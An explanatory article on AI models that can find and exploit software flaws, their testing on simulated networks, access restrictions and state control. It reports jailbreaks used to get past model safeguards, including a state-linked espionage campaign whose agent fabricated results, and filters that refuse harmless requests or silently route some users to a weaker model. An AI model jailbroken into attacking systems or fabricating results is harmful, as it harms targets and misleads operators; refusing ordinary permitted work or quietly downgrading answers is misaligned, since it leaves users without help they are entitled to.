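# State control and general availability of AI models that can be used as cyber weapons

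## Cyber-capable AI models and the degrees of access to them

A cyber-capable AI model is one that can find and exploit software flaws well enough to carry out serious attacks with little human help. Models began to meet this definition in late 2025 and 2026. Most were the newest versions of general assistants that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI already sold for writing, research and programming, so their developers, and soon governments, had to decide who could use them. Some observers expect nation states to take control of such models, while others expect restrictions to work only until rival developers reproduce the capability. Much of the dispute depends on the meaning of "available", which can refer to several quite different arrangements.

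### How general skill becomes intrusion

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, SpaceXAI's Grok and Google's Gemini as examples. It calls the countries that host the developers "producer states", in practice the United States and China.

Developers train these models to write code, reason through problems and keep working on long tasks, and hacking skill seems to develop as a by-product. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), Anthropic's technical account of a model it announced in April 2026, states that the company did not explicitly train the model for hacking. Outsiders cannot check that claim, but it fits the observation by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that Mythos and OpenAI's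 GPT-5.5 are general-purpose models that turned out to be extraordinarily good at cyber tasks.

Finding a flaw is largely reading code and asking where its author's assumptions fail. One of Anthropic's examples comes from OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Its networking code checked that the end of a range of numbers was valid but did not check the start, which was harmless on its own. However, the same routine would crash if a number was both below one value and above another. That looks impossible, but fixed-size numbers in a computer wrap round, like a car's odometer, and the missing check let in a value so far out of range that both comparisons came out true. Anyone who could reach such a machine over the network could have crashed it. The flaw was 27 years old and, until the model found it, was a zero-day, meaning a flaw with no fix because the maker does not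 yet know of it.

A model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, turns that text into actions by supplying tools, memory and checking steps. Anthropic used a simple scaffold that put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model to look for a flaw. The model read the code, guessed at a weakness, ran the program to test the guess, and wrote a report if the guess was right. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had ranked as most likely to contain flaws. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and significant. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000.

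Using a flaw takes a further skill. An exploit is an input or program that turns the flaw into something the attacker wants, such as running their own code on the victim's machine. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proof of concept shows only that the flaw is real and reachable. The paper reports results on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 since-patched flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The test divides the steps from flaw to full exploit into 16 capabilities and checks each separately. Every model in the test could trigger the flaws. On the common scaffold, only Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code, which it did for 21 of the 41 flaws.

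*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, also concludes that the model was a clear advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws is harder to establish because earlier models were already good at that. For the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

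Even a working exploit seldom gets an attacker far, because modern systems have several layers of defense. A browser, for instance, runs a web page's code in a sandbox, a walled-off area meant to keep it away from the rest of the machine. In one case Mythos Preview chained four flaws to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. An attacker breaking into a company's network works through a similar chain across many machines, mapping the network, stealing a password, logging in to another machine, gaining higher privileges, and then repeating these steps. Much of this takes persistence rather than brilliance, so models that get better at long, ordinary programming tasks also get better at it.

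How much of this capability comes from the model itself is debatable. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) argues that offensive capability belongs to the model, the scaffold and the test procedure together. The researchers gave a very small model (1.2 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training) a program with nine planted flaws. The model found all nine with a full scaffold, but none that a crash could confirm without the scaffold's hand-written components, which included pattern detectors and prepared exploits. The result evidently depended mostly on those components, so the experiment is weak evidence that a good scaffold makes a small model dangerous in unfamiliar software. It better supports the narrower claim that a score describes a whole system, and that withholding one model withholds only part of it.

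### The same skill in defence

Defenders have to find flaws before they can fix them, and large organisations, which have far more flaws than they can fix at once, also need to know which ones an attacker could use. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders should attack their own systems with AI agents, because a list of weaknesses does not show how an attack would unfold. Some already do something similar. Epoch AI cites Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into one serious exploit, and could then tell which minor flaws deserved attention. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent two weeks using such models to attack a copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems.

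Fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of random inputs to software and watch for crashes, are a precedent. When they first came into wide use, people worried that they would help attackers, and Carlini and colleagues concede that they did. Today fuzzers are a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to eventually become one too, though the period before that may be rough.

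The roughness comes from timing, because an attacker can use a flaw the day it is found, whereas a defender has to write a fix, test it, distribute it and get people to install it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found. The programmer Willison (2026) relays Drew Breunig's argument that if more computing keeps turning up more exploits, a defender has to spend more on looking for them than attackers do. Even a temporary head start is therefore useful to defenders, and Anthropic gave this as its reason for releasing the model first to selected companies and open-source developers, under the name Project Glasswing.

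### Measuring the capability on a simulated network

For some years the usual test was the capture-the-flag puzzle, in which a model must break into a small prepared system and retrieve hidden text. These puzzles are easy to score, but *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that they are unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing the monitoring a real intruder would face. They also test skills one at a time, so a model may solve each puzzle yet lose track of what it is doing in a long operation.

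AISI therefore began to build cyber ranges, simulated networks of several machines whose weaknesses form a connected path. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and has a path of 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the entire network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The institute gives the model access to the network and an objective, and the model has to find and carry out the steps on its own. The score is the number of steps it completes. Each attempt can use at most 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

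Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole network. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, which means the failed attempts averaged about 18 steps. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a conventional 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 65%. The model was still improving with more tokens when it reached the limit, so a user with more money might get better results than AISI did.

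The larger uncertainty comes from the network's weak defences. It had no security staff and little of the defensive software that companies often run, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so a clumsy intruder would have scored the same as a stealthy one. That matters because, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had observed weeks earlier that AI-run attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker has to obtain. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside, and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

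Later tests have closed some of this gap. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over a network with stronger security controls and no planted attack path, although a configuration error gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network had automated protection but still no human or AI team to respond. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the National Cyber Security Centre's warning that the result does not show a model evading a capable security team.

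### The degrees of access

Developers and governments can do little to separate the offensive and defensive uses of cyber skills, so they mostly try to control who can use them. Access arrangements range from open to closed.

| Degree of access | Who can use the cyber functions | Who can end the access |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware to run the model | Nobody, once people have copies |
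| General availability without cyber limits | Anyone who pays or signs up | The developer, or a government that orders it to |
| General availability with cyber functions blocked | No ordinary customer, unless the block fails | The developer, or a government that orders it to |
| Vetted access | Persons and organisations that have passed a check | The developer or a government, user by user |
| Use inside the developer only | The developer's own staff | The developer, or a government that orders it to |
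| Use by the state only | Agencies that the government chooses | The state |

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter, though the largest need far more memory than a personal computer has. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. A company or a well-funded criminal group can still rent such hardware. Whoever holds the weights can also train away the model's safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from giving dangerous help.

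General availability means that anyone, or anyone who pays, can use a model without vetting. Commercial models nearly always come with some safeguards, so "without cyber limits" is a matter of degree. Safeguards can also be bypassed with a jailbreak, which gets a model to do what they should block. In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state jailbroke a commercial coding agent and used it for an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski add that only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, and that the agent fabricated results, which its operators had to check by hand.

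Some models are available to the public with only their cyber functions blocked. The clearest example is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, which uses automatic filters called classifiers to detect dangerous requests. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 scored about as well as the related but more restricted Mythos 5 where the classifiers did not intervene, and about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.8 where they did. Customers therefore still get roughly the older model's performance in blocked areas.

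A weakness of filters like these is that a security engineer testing her own company's server and an attacker testing someone else's may send much the same request. Vetted access screens users instead of requests, so only approved people or organisations may use the model, or its cyber functions. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program works this way, and Cheng and colleagues say it lets the company block suspicious use more aggressively without cutting off legitimate defenders.

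New models are generally available only to their developer for some time. Anthropic's researchers had been using Mythos Preview to search for flaws for several weeks before the public heard of it. State-only use has no equally clear example. The nearest is probably the US order of June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which was an export control, a law or order that requires a government licence before an item or technology goes to foreigners. It shut out foreigners rather than private users in general, but Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from others and switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier models is now a privilege that the producer state grants and can withdraw within days. A state with that power does not need to own the company. Control of this sort, through rules, contracts and pressure, is called soft nationalisation.

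### Three meanings of "available"

People who ask whether the public will keep its access to strong models may mean access to the best model at the time. The public did not have that in April 2026, because Anthropic gave only chosen partners access to Mythos Preview. Outsiders cannot always tell whether the public has the best model, because a developer may have a better one that it has not announced.

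They may instead want to know whether the public gets a given level of capability some months later. That depends on the lag, which is how long a following developer takes to match the leader at that level. Distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can shorten the lag. In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months, and by late July Kimi K3 had completed AISI's 32-step network once in ten attempts. With a steady lag of, say, eight months, the public would never have the best model but would get each level of capability eight months after the leader reached it. Whether that delay is long enough to be useful depends on how much defenders patch in that time.

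A model can be available to the public with or without its cyber functions. Someone who subscribed to Fable 5 in June 2026 had something close to Anthropic's best model for ordinary programming, but an older model's ability for much of the hacking. The public therefore had access to the frontier, except for its most dangerous part. Kimi K3 was behind the leading models, but what cyber skill it had came with the weights.

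## The argument that states will take control, and the reply that rivals will catch up

Well before the strongest AI models could hack, people already expected governments to take control of them. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that some form of US government AI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He was writing about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, and autonomous hacking was only one of several demonstrations he thought might alarm the government into acting.

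After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, others applied similar reasoning to models that already existed. One contributor to an online AI safety forum predicted that the public would probably never again have the best current model. Another expected soft nationalisation, and said they would be surprised if the US government let companies have secret models far stronger than any on sale without demanding privileged access and some control.

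Few of these writers make every step of the argument explicit. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. A cyber-capable model has military value.
2. Safeguards cannot reliably separate its harmless uses from its harmful ones.
3. Only a few firms, with very large data centres, can build such a model, so a state can control them.
4. Security agencies would rather keep such a model to themselves than see it spread.
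5. The best models will therefore cease to be generally available.

How much the public would lose depends mainly on whether developers can reliably block a model's harmful cyber functions without blocking the rest. If they can, a state might be satisfied with those safeguards, and anyone could still use the best model for programming or research. Otherwise, the state has to either accept the danger or restrict the whole model.

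### Military value

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists "superweapons" that might let one state dominate others, including an AI cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. No public test has shown an AI model doing anything close to that. The models that AISI tested took over simulated company networks that no human team was defending.

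But a model can have military value well short of that. Intelligence agencies use zero-days to enter systems their targets believe are secure, and a model that quickly finds and exploits such flaws gives them more ways in.

Joshua Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, doubts that a larger supply of flaws helps attackers much. He has worked in security for many years, and recalls that when his employers commissioned penetration tests (trial attacks on their own systems), the testers reached their objectives alarmingly often. He thinks attackers can generally break into a network when they choose to, so a lack of zero-days does not hold them back. He is probably right about ordinary companies, which have years of unfixed problems, but less clearly right about a military network or a modern browser, where easy ways in are rarer. An intelligence agency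 would pay for the skill at writing browser exploits that set Mythos Preview apart in the ExploitBench tests.

### Whether safeguards can separate the uses

Anthropic concedes much of the point about safeguards. The WIRED article *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* reports that when the company launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it acknowledged that defenders and attackers may send the same queries. The Trump administration issued its export order that month because it believed that users could disable Fable 5's safeguards and reach the full capabilities of Mythos 5.

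In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought the White House was alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write a proof of concept, which helps defenders as well as attackers. In his view, only the restricted models, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack. If he is right, the bypass exposed a fairly minor part of the capability.

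Even so, his account gives a government little reason to rely on safeguards in general. Officials who worry about the worst case may assume that the next bypass will expose more. The premise therefore holds in the form the argument requires, which is that nobody can promise a government that safeguards will keep working, even though some work some of the time.

### Few firms and large data centres

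A state can control a technology more easily if only a few organisations can make it. Aschenbrenner expected computing clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which would leave two or three leading developers. In the 2026 forum debate, one participant welcomed this trend because a government would have to supervise perhaps four companies instead of billions of individuals.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments control AI chips the way they control enriched uranium. Chips are easier to control than algorithms, which anyone can copy, because they are physical objects that few companies can make, and most of the computing power for AI sits in large data centres. A seller would need a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still where the buyer had declared them. The chips could also measure the delay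 of signals from several known points to establish which country they were in. Governments would also help to protect model weights from theft, and developers would maintain safeguards against malicious users.

Control over chips mostly limits who can train a strong model. It does much less to limit who can run an existing one, because someone who obtains the weights doesn't need to train the model, and running it takes far less computing power than training it.

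*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, asks which hard step the United States could stop China from reproducing. The scaffold seems a poor candidate, since the start-up that employs the writer built an effective one in a few months with a few engineers. Chips are a better candidate, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues' plan depends on them so heavily.

Theft is another weakness. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) contends that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the leading US developers, though outsiders cannot check this. The paper calls for more state involvement on the grounds that private companies cannot protect themselves against such an adversary, and Aschenbrenner thought that security alone might require a government project. But if the claim is true, a government cannot keep the models in American hands just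 by telling American companies whom they may serve. It would also have to take over much of the companies' security.

### What security agencies want

In *Cut Off*, Anton Leicht suggests that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, would want to know which of its stock of zero-days a new model can find, so that it can use them before everyone installs the fixes. He also thinks that intelligence agencies would by habit limit an adversary's access even if doing so harmed the economy or annoyed allies. He infers this from the agencies' interests and reports no stated policy.

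In a letter of 13 May 2026, which Rep. Latta's office (2026) published, members of Congress instead asked the National Cyber Director, a White House official, for a plan to expand controlled access to such models for trusted defenders. Controlled access would still exclude the general public, but it is hard to reconcile with exclusive use by the state. The letter shows that an agency that wanted exclusive use would meet opposition in Washington.

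Agencies also have their own reasons to share. American banks and power companies run much of the same software as foreign targets, so a flaw that the NSA keeps secret also stays unpatched at home. It seems safer to assume that security agencies want to use a strong model first and have a say over who gets it next. That weaker premise supports a delay in general availability, but not a permanent state monopoly.

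### Control without ownership, and scarcity without control

Writers who foresee or favour state control describe different arrangements. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches people across most mental work. Aschenbrenner expected a looser arrangement, similar to the US military's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, in which the leading developers would agree more or less voluntarily to merge.

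Hendrycks and colleagues reject a single government project. The project would need a vast compound that would be easy to see by satellite and hit with missiles, and they think China would sabotage it before accepting a permanent American advantage. They want the great powers to deter one another from seeking a monopoly while keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small hostile states.

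In the staged release Leicht describes, a new model goes first to the US national security agencies, which may delay it while they repair their own systems or attack others. It then goes to trusted defenders, most of them American firms, and after that to companies that pass strict checks on their identity and purposes. Everyone else gets it a few months after its development, often only through a chatbot or another limited product. By the time the model is available without restrictions, the next one has already entered the same process.

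| Writer | Form of control | What the public would still get |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | A national project run through defence contracts or a joint venture | Civilian uses once the most dangerous period has passed, and open models a couple of years behind |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Licensed chips, guarded weights and safeguards, with no single monopoly | AI without its most catastrophic capabilities |
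| Leicht | Agencies first, then approved firms | The same model some months later, with limits |

Events in the first half of 2026 most resembled state control without ownership. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says that companies remain nominally free to release their models but increasingly have to meet standards that officials devise in secret and enforce at their own discretion.

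Aschenbrenner's forecast is still unresolved, since the period he gave for the start of a government project runs through 2028. *How did Leopold do?* (2026), a review in which Anthropic's Claude did most of the analysis, found in March 2026 that the government's response was behind his predictions. That finding is out of date because it came a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and three months before the export order. The order was much cruder than the project he described, but it established that Washington would intervene. The review also found that open models had done better than he foresaw. He had expected them to trail by a couple of years, and much of his case for a government project assumes that a protected lead will last.

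The public could also lose access to the best models even if no government takes control. Leicht names three causes: security, scarce computing power and the interests of the US government. The first two give companies their own reasons to restrict access. A developer that sells a model to everyone also sells it to rivals who may distil it, and it will struggle to recover its research costs if they have a copy within six months. Every additional user of a frontier model also takes up computing power that the developer could sell to someone else, whereas one more customer for ordinary software costs almost nothing.

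The forum contributor likewise based the prediction on company policies, believing that no serious competitor to Anthropic would release a stronger model without restrictions. The release of a strong model only to selected customers therefore does not prove that a state was responsible for the restriction. That depends on who made the decision and whether the company could have refused.

### The reply that rivals will catch up

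Critics of state control usually begin by arguing that if cyber skill is a by-product of general progress in programming and reasoning, every developer that makes this progress will acquire it. Several developers are only months apart, so a government that restricts one firm's model delays the capability only until the others catch up, and the restriction achieves very little after that.

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, argues in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) that the problem is the general rise in AI capabilities and that no single model matters much. He assumes that other frontier developers are at most a few months behind Anthropic and that open models are less than a year behind. He is well informed, but he does not derive these estimates from measurements.

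His best evidence concerns the scaffold, which he calls a harness. After Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do, open-source programmers tried to get similar results from other models. A company in Prague used a smaller, cheaper model with a more sophisticated harness to reproduce the few capabilities that Anthropic had disclosed in enough detail for outsiders to verify. This work needs no giant data centre, so control over chips would hardly slow it. But the result covers only those capabilities, and a team that already knows a flaw exists has an easier task than one that must discover it.

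Schneier also gives a reason to think restriction might help. He says Fable 5 differs from earlier models more in how little help it needs than in raw ability. Experts could already get comparable results from other models, but Fable 5 let anyone get them easily. If he is right, withholding it would do little to stop skilled groups but would hinder unskilled ones more, at least until someone packages the better harnesses for general use.

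People inside the industry also expect the capability to spread. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told WIRED in April that the world should prepare for such capabilities to be broadly available in 6, 12 or 24 months. The security consultant Tarah Wheeler suggested in *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* that other companies probably had them already and were holding them back to see how the government treated Anthropic. Her suggestion is speculative, but if true it would support both sides, because rivals would have caught up and pressure on one firm would have been enough to keep the others' models off the market.

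Within days of the June 2026 order, Stamos and other security specialists made this argument in an open letter asking the government to lift its restrictions. Fortune (2026) counted more than 125 signatories by 16 June. Schneier and Vinh Nguyen, a former AI officer at the NSA, both signed. The letter listed other models that could do what had alarmed the White House, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet, and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7. The signatories concluded that the order had taken the best tools from defenders without removing any real risk.

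The comparison is a strong argument against banning Fable 5 if the government was worried about the proof of concept, but a much weaker one against banning Mythos 5, which the order also covered. Stamos himself says that only Mythos 5 and its predecessor could build fully autonomous attacks, so in June the most dangerous capability was still confined to one company's restricted models.

*Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, published in Transformer, comes to a similar conclusion, although its writer has backed every serious attempt at AI oversight. The writer accepts that the capability is real and is inclined to believe the officials who described the threat, but argues that an export control works only on something that exists in one place, and that Mythos's capabilities were increasingly turning up elsewhere.

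Saxe opposes restriction because he thinks defenders have more to gain from AI than attackers, an argument that would apply even if rivals never caught up. Defenders are short of labour and know of far more problems than they can fix, he argues, and he hopes that every human security engineer will eventually have a hundred AI agents to help. Attackers, by contrast, already get in. If a shortage of flaws had been holding them back, one would expect AI tools to have produced a surge in observed break-ins, but he points out that this has not happened so far.

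This evidence is weaker than it looks. The models best at writing exploits had mostly been limited to vetted users, so we cannot infer from the absence of a surge what would happen without that restriction. Saxe does accept that locking down a frontier model may someday make sense, and says he would then support it.

### The precedent of GPT-2

Several participants in the forum debate disputed the prediction of permanent restriction by citing GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the full version for fear of malicious use, then released that version in November of the same year. Companies have since sold far more capable models to anyone who will pay. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview looked to the sceptics like a repeat of this episode, and like a way to gain publicity by presenting a product as too good to sell.

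The precedent shows that a developer's early alarm can be wrong and that a restriction can be short. But it is a poor guide to the present case. The feared harm from GPT-2, a flood of convincing false text, was largely a prediction when OpenAI raised it. Mythos Preview had already found real flaws in widely used software, and AISI tested it independently.

GPT-2 is also a weak example of rivals forcing a developer to release a model, since OpenAI chose to publish it. The image generator DALL-E, which participants also mentioned, fits the catch-up argument better. OpenAI announced it in January 2021 without releasing the model, and in August 2022 another group released Stable Diffusion, a comparable system whose weights anyone could download. After that, withholding DALL-E could no longer keep image generation from the public. No government tried to stop Stable Diffusion, so we cannot tell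 from this case whether one could have.

### Several firms, two producer states and a lead of months

Those who expect state control can reply that a government could restrict rivals too. The United States has legal authority over all its leading developers, and an order covering Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI would leave no American rival to offer a substitute. The open letter's complaint that GPT-5.5 could do the same things would then become an argument for a wider order. Such an order would be much harder politically, since it would affect far more customers and several of the country's most valuable companies at once.

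Action by the United States alone would not reach foreign developers or the open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so the argument also depends on China acting. Hendrycks and colleagues think it might, because no great power wants terrorists to have AI that can attack infrastructure, just as none wants them to have fissile material. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons while remaining enemies. Each state that produces these models could also restrict its own out of self-interest, without any agreement.

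Schneier is much less hopeful. He agrees that the problem requires coordination across all of humanity, but sees no institution able to provide it and no willingness in the United States to regulate the companies even-handedly. The nuclear comparison is also imperfect. A country does not give up a large civilian export business when it joins the effort against nuclear proliferation, but a Chinese developer that stops publishing its weights loses one of its main ways of winning users abroad.

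People disagree about short leads partly because they have different uses for a lead in mind. Aschenbrenner wrote that a lead of months could decide a military conflict, but he meant a lead in superintelligence, which would speed up all other weapons research. A few months with a better hacking model is less valuable, but it can still be very useful to an intelligence agency, which could break into foreign networks and install backdoors that remain after the original flaw is fixed. Defenders can use the same months to patch their systems. Even Schneier grants that a delay might be useful if people used it well.

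A state could also keep renewing its lead. If access to each new model is restricted for the first few months, the state always has a better model than the public does, even though no single model stays exclusive for long. The catch-up argument does not rule this out, because the state can have a newer model by the time rivals reproduce the previous one.

### The best model of the day and a fixed level of capability

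The forum contributor who predicted that the public would never again have the best model added that the public would almost certainly get one as strong as Mythos in time. Schneier does not deny that the leading developers will stay ahead. His argument is about a fixed level of capability, while the contributor's prediction about the best model is about rank.

Both arguments can be right if the lag is steady, but the size of the leader's advantage depends on how fast models improve. Suppose that the length of the tasks a leading model can complete doubles every four months, and that the best public model trails by eight months. The leading model is two doublings ahead, so it can complete tasks four times as long. If progress speeds up to a doubling every two months, the factor grows to sixteen, even though public models still reach each capability eight months after the leader. In general,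 the factor is 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) models the economics behind this. As training methods improve, a developer needs less computing power to reach a given level of capability, so smaller developers can afford what only the largest could before. The paper calls this the access effect. The same improvements let the largest developers achieve more with the computing power they already have, which it calls the performance effect. In its example, the largest investor reaches a capability first, and by the time a middling investor reaches it, the largest can build something substantially better. Leicht makes the same point about prices, saying that Mythos-level capability might be very cheap next year but a "Mythos 2" will not be cheaper than Mythos.

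Which of the two matters depends on the user. A small company that wants help with its code can do well with last year's capability. Intelligence services competing with each other need the best available, and Leicht thinks many firms do too.

A given hacking capability also becomes less useful as defenders repair their systems. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast software such as Chrome, which is updated often, with the systems that run critical infrastructure, where known flaws can stay open for years or decades because operators cannot interrupt the service or the maker has gone out of business. If a model reaches the public eight months late, most of the browser flaws it could have exploited may already be fixed, while nearly all of those in a water plant may remain. An eight-month restriction on the best model would therefore mainly help people who can patch in that time.

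## Anthropic and OpenAI reserve cyber functions for vetted users

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it kept the model off general sale to give defenders this kind of head start. The company claimed in its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It predicted that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely. OpenAI later restricted access to the strongest cyber functions of its own models. Both companies introduced these restrictions voluntarily, although the US government soon became involved in Anthropic's.

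### Mythos Preview and its first users

Anthropic's researchers reported that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Besides the OpenBSD flaw, they described a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to encode and decode video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Anthropic said the model found nearly all the flaws without human guidance.

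Outsiders could at first check only a small part of this. Anthropic described flaws that maintainers had already fixed. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, which hides a document's contents but lets a company prove later that it held the document on a given date. This sensibly avoided helping attackers, but people had to take the total on trust for a while.

Anthropic picked the first users itself. The eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could search their own systems and open-source code for flaws, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. After that, the model would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output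 tokens.

Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to eventually do so with models of the same class. To do this, it needed filters that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It intended to try the filters first on a new version of Claude Opus, a less capable line, where a failure would do less harm.

Over the next two months Anthropic loosened the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that in May Anthropic let partners share their findings outside the programme, with regulators, industry bodies and the public. The US government reportedly objected when Anthropic wanted to admit more organisations. On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members, after several weeks of work with Anthropic's partners, the security industry and the US government. The government therefore seems to have influenced admissions even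 before its export order of 12 June, though outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic could have admitted the new members without its consent.

### One model under two names

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it said differ only in their safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5. Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards, went to the Glasswing partners as a replacement for Mythos Preview. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview.

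Fable 5's classifiers cover requests related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. When they intervene, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic's early data showed no switch in more than 95% of sessions, but that is an average over all customers, and security engineers may trigger the filters much more often than people who write business reports.

The public model still has the cyber skill, so the split is only as strong as the filters. In Anthropic's own tests, the filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on cyberattack tasks, but the testers did not try to get around them. Participants in an external bug bounty did try, and in over 1,000 hours of testing they found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole range of harmful tasks. AISI also tried, and made some progress towards one in a brief initial period of testing.

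Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. It aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch the people using them before they do large-scale harm. It therefore keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic.

Anthropic kept this split in later versions. On 1 September, it made Fable 5.1 generally available but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

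### The safety margin

A filter that blocks only clearly harmful requests will let some harmful ones through, so Anthropic's filters also block some requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this extra blocking the safety margin, and wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch.

To decide what to block, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

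- **Prohibited use** includes writing ransomware and sabotaging a power supply. These tasks help attackers far more than defenders, so the filters should block all of them.
- **High-risk dual use** covers the daily work of penetration testers, such as writing exploits and moving from machine to machine inside a network. What makes this legitimate is the system owner's permission, which a filter cannot see, so Fable 5 blocks it too.
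- **Low-risk dual use** includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them, and they make up much of the safety margin.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging or analysing logs, should pass, though the filters catch some of it by mistake.

The rarer attackers are, the more harmless requests a filter's safety margin blocks for each harmful one it stops. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of every 100,000 cyber-related requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 90 of them while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest, or about 1,000 harmless requests. A stricter setting might catch 99 harmful requests but wrongly block 5% of the rest, or about 5,000. It would then stop nine more harmful requests but block about 4,000 more harmless ones. When harmful requests are this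 rare, most of the requests that even a fairly accurate filter blocks are harmless.

In return, the margin offers some protection against jailbreaks as well as missed requests. A minor jailbreak may unlock only tasks within the margin, which are of little use to an attacker.

The day after Fable 5 launched, Claburn (2026) described in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* ordinary users' complaints that the model would not answer harmless questions. Anthropic added another filter before Fable 5 returned to sale after the export order. The company admits that this filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

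Users were also angry about a safeguard unrelated to hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 routed some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page safety document, and it promised more transparency after the backlash.

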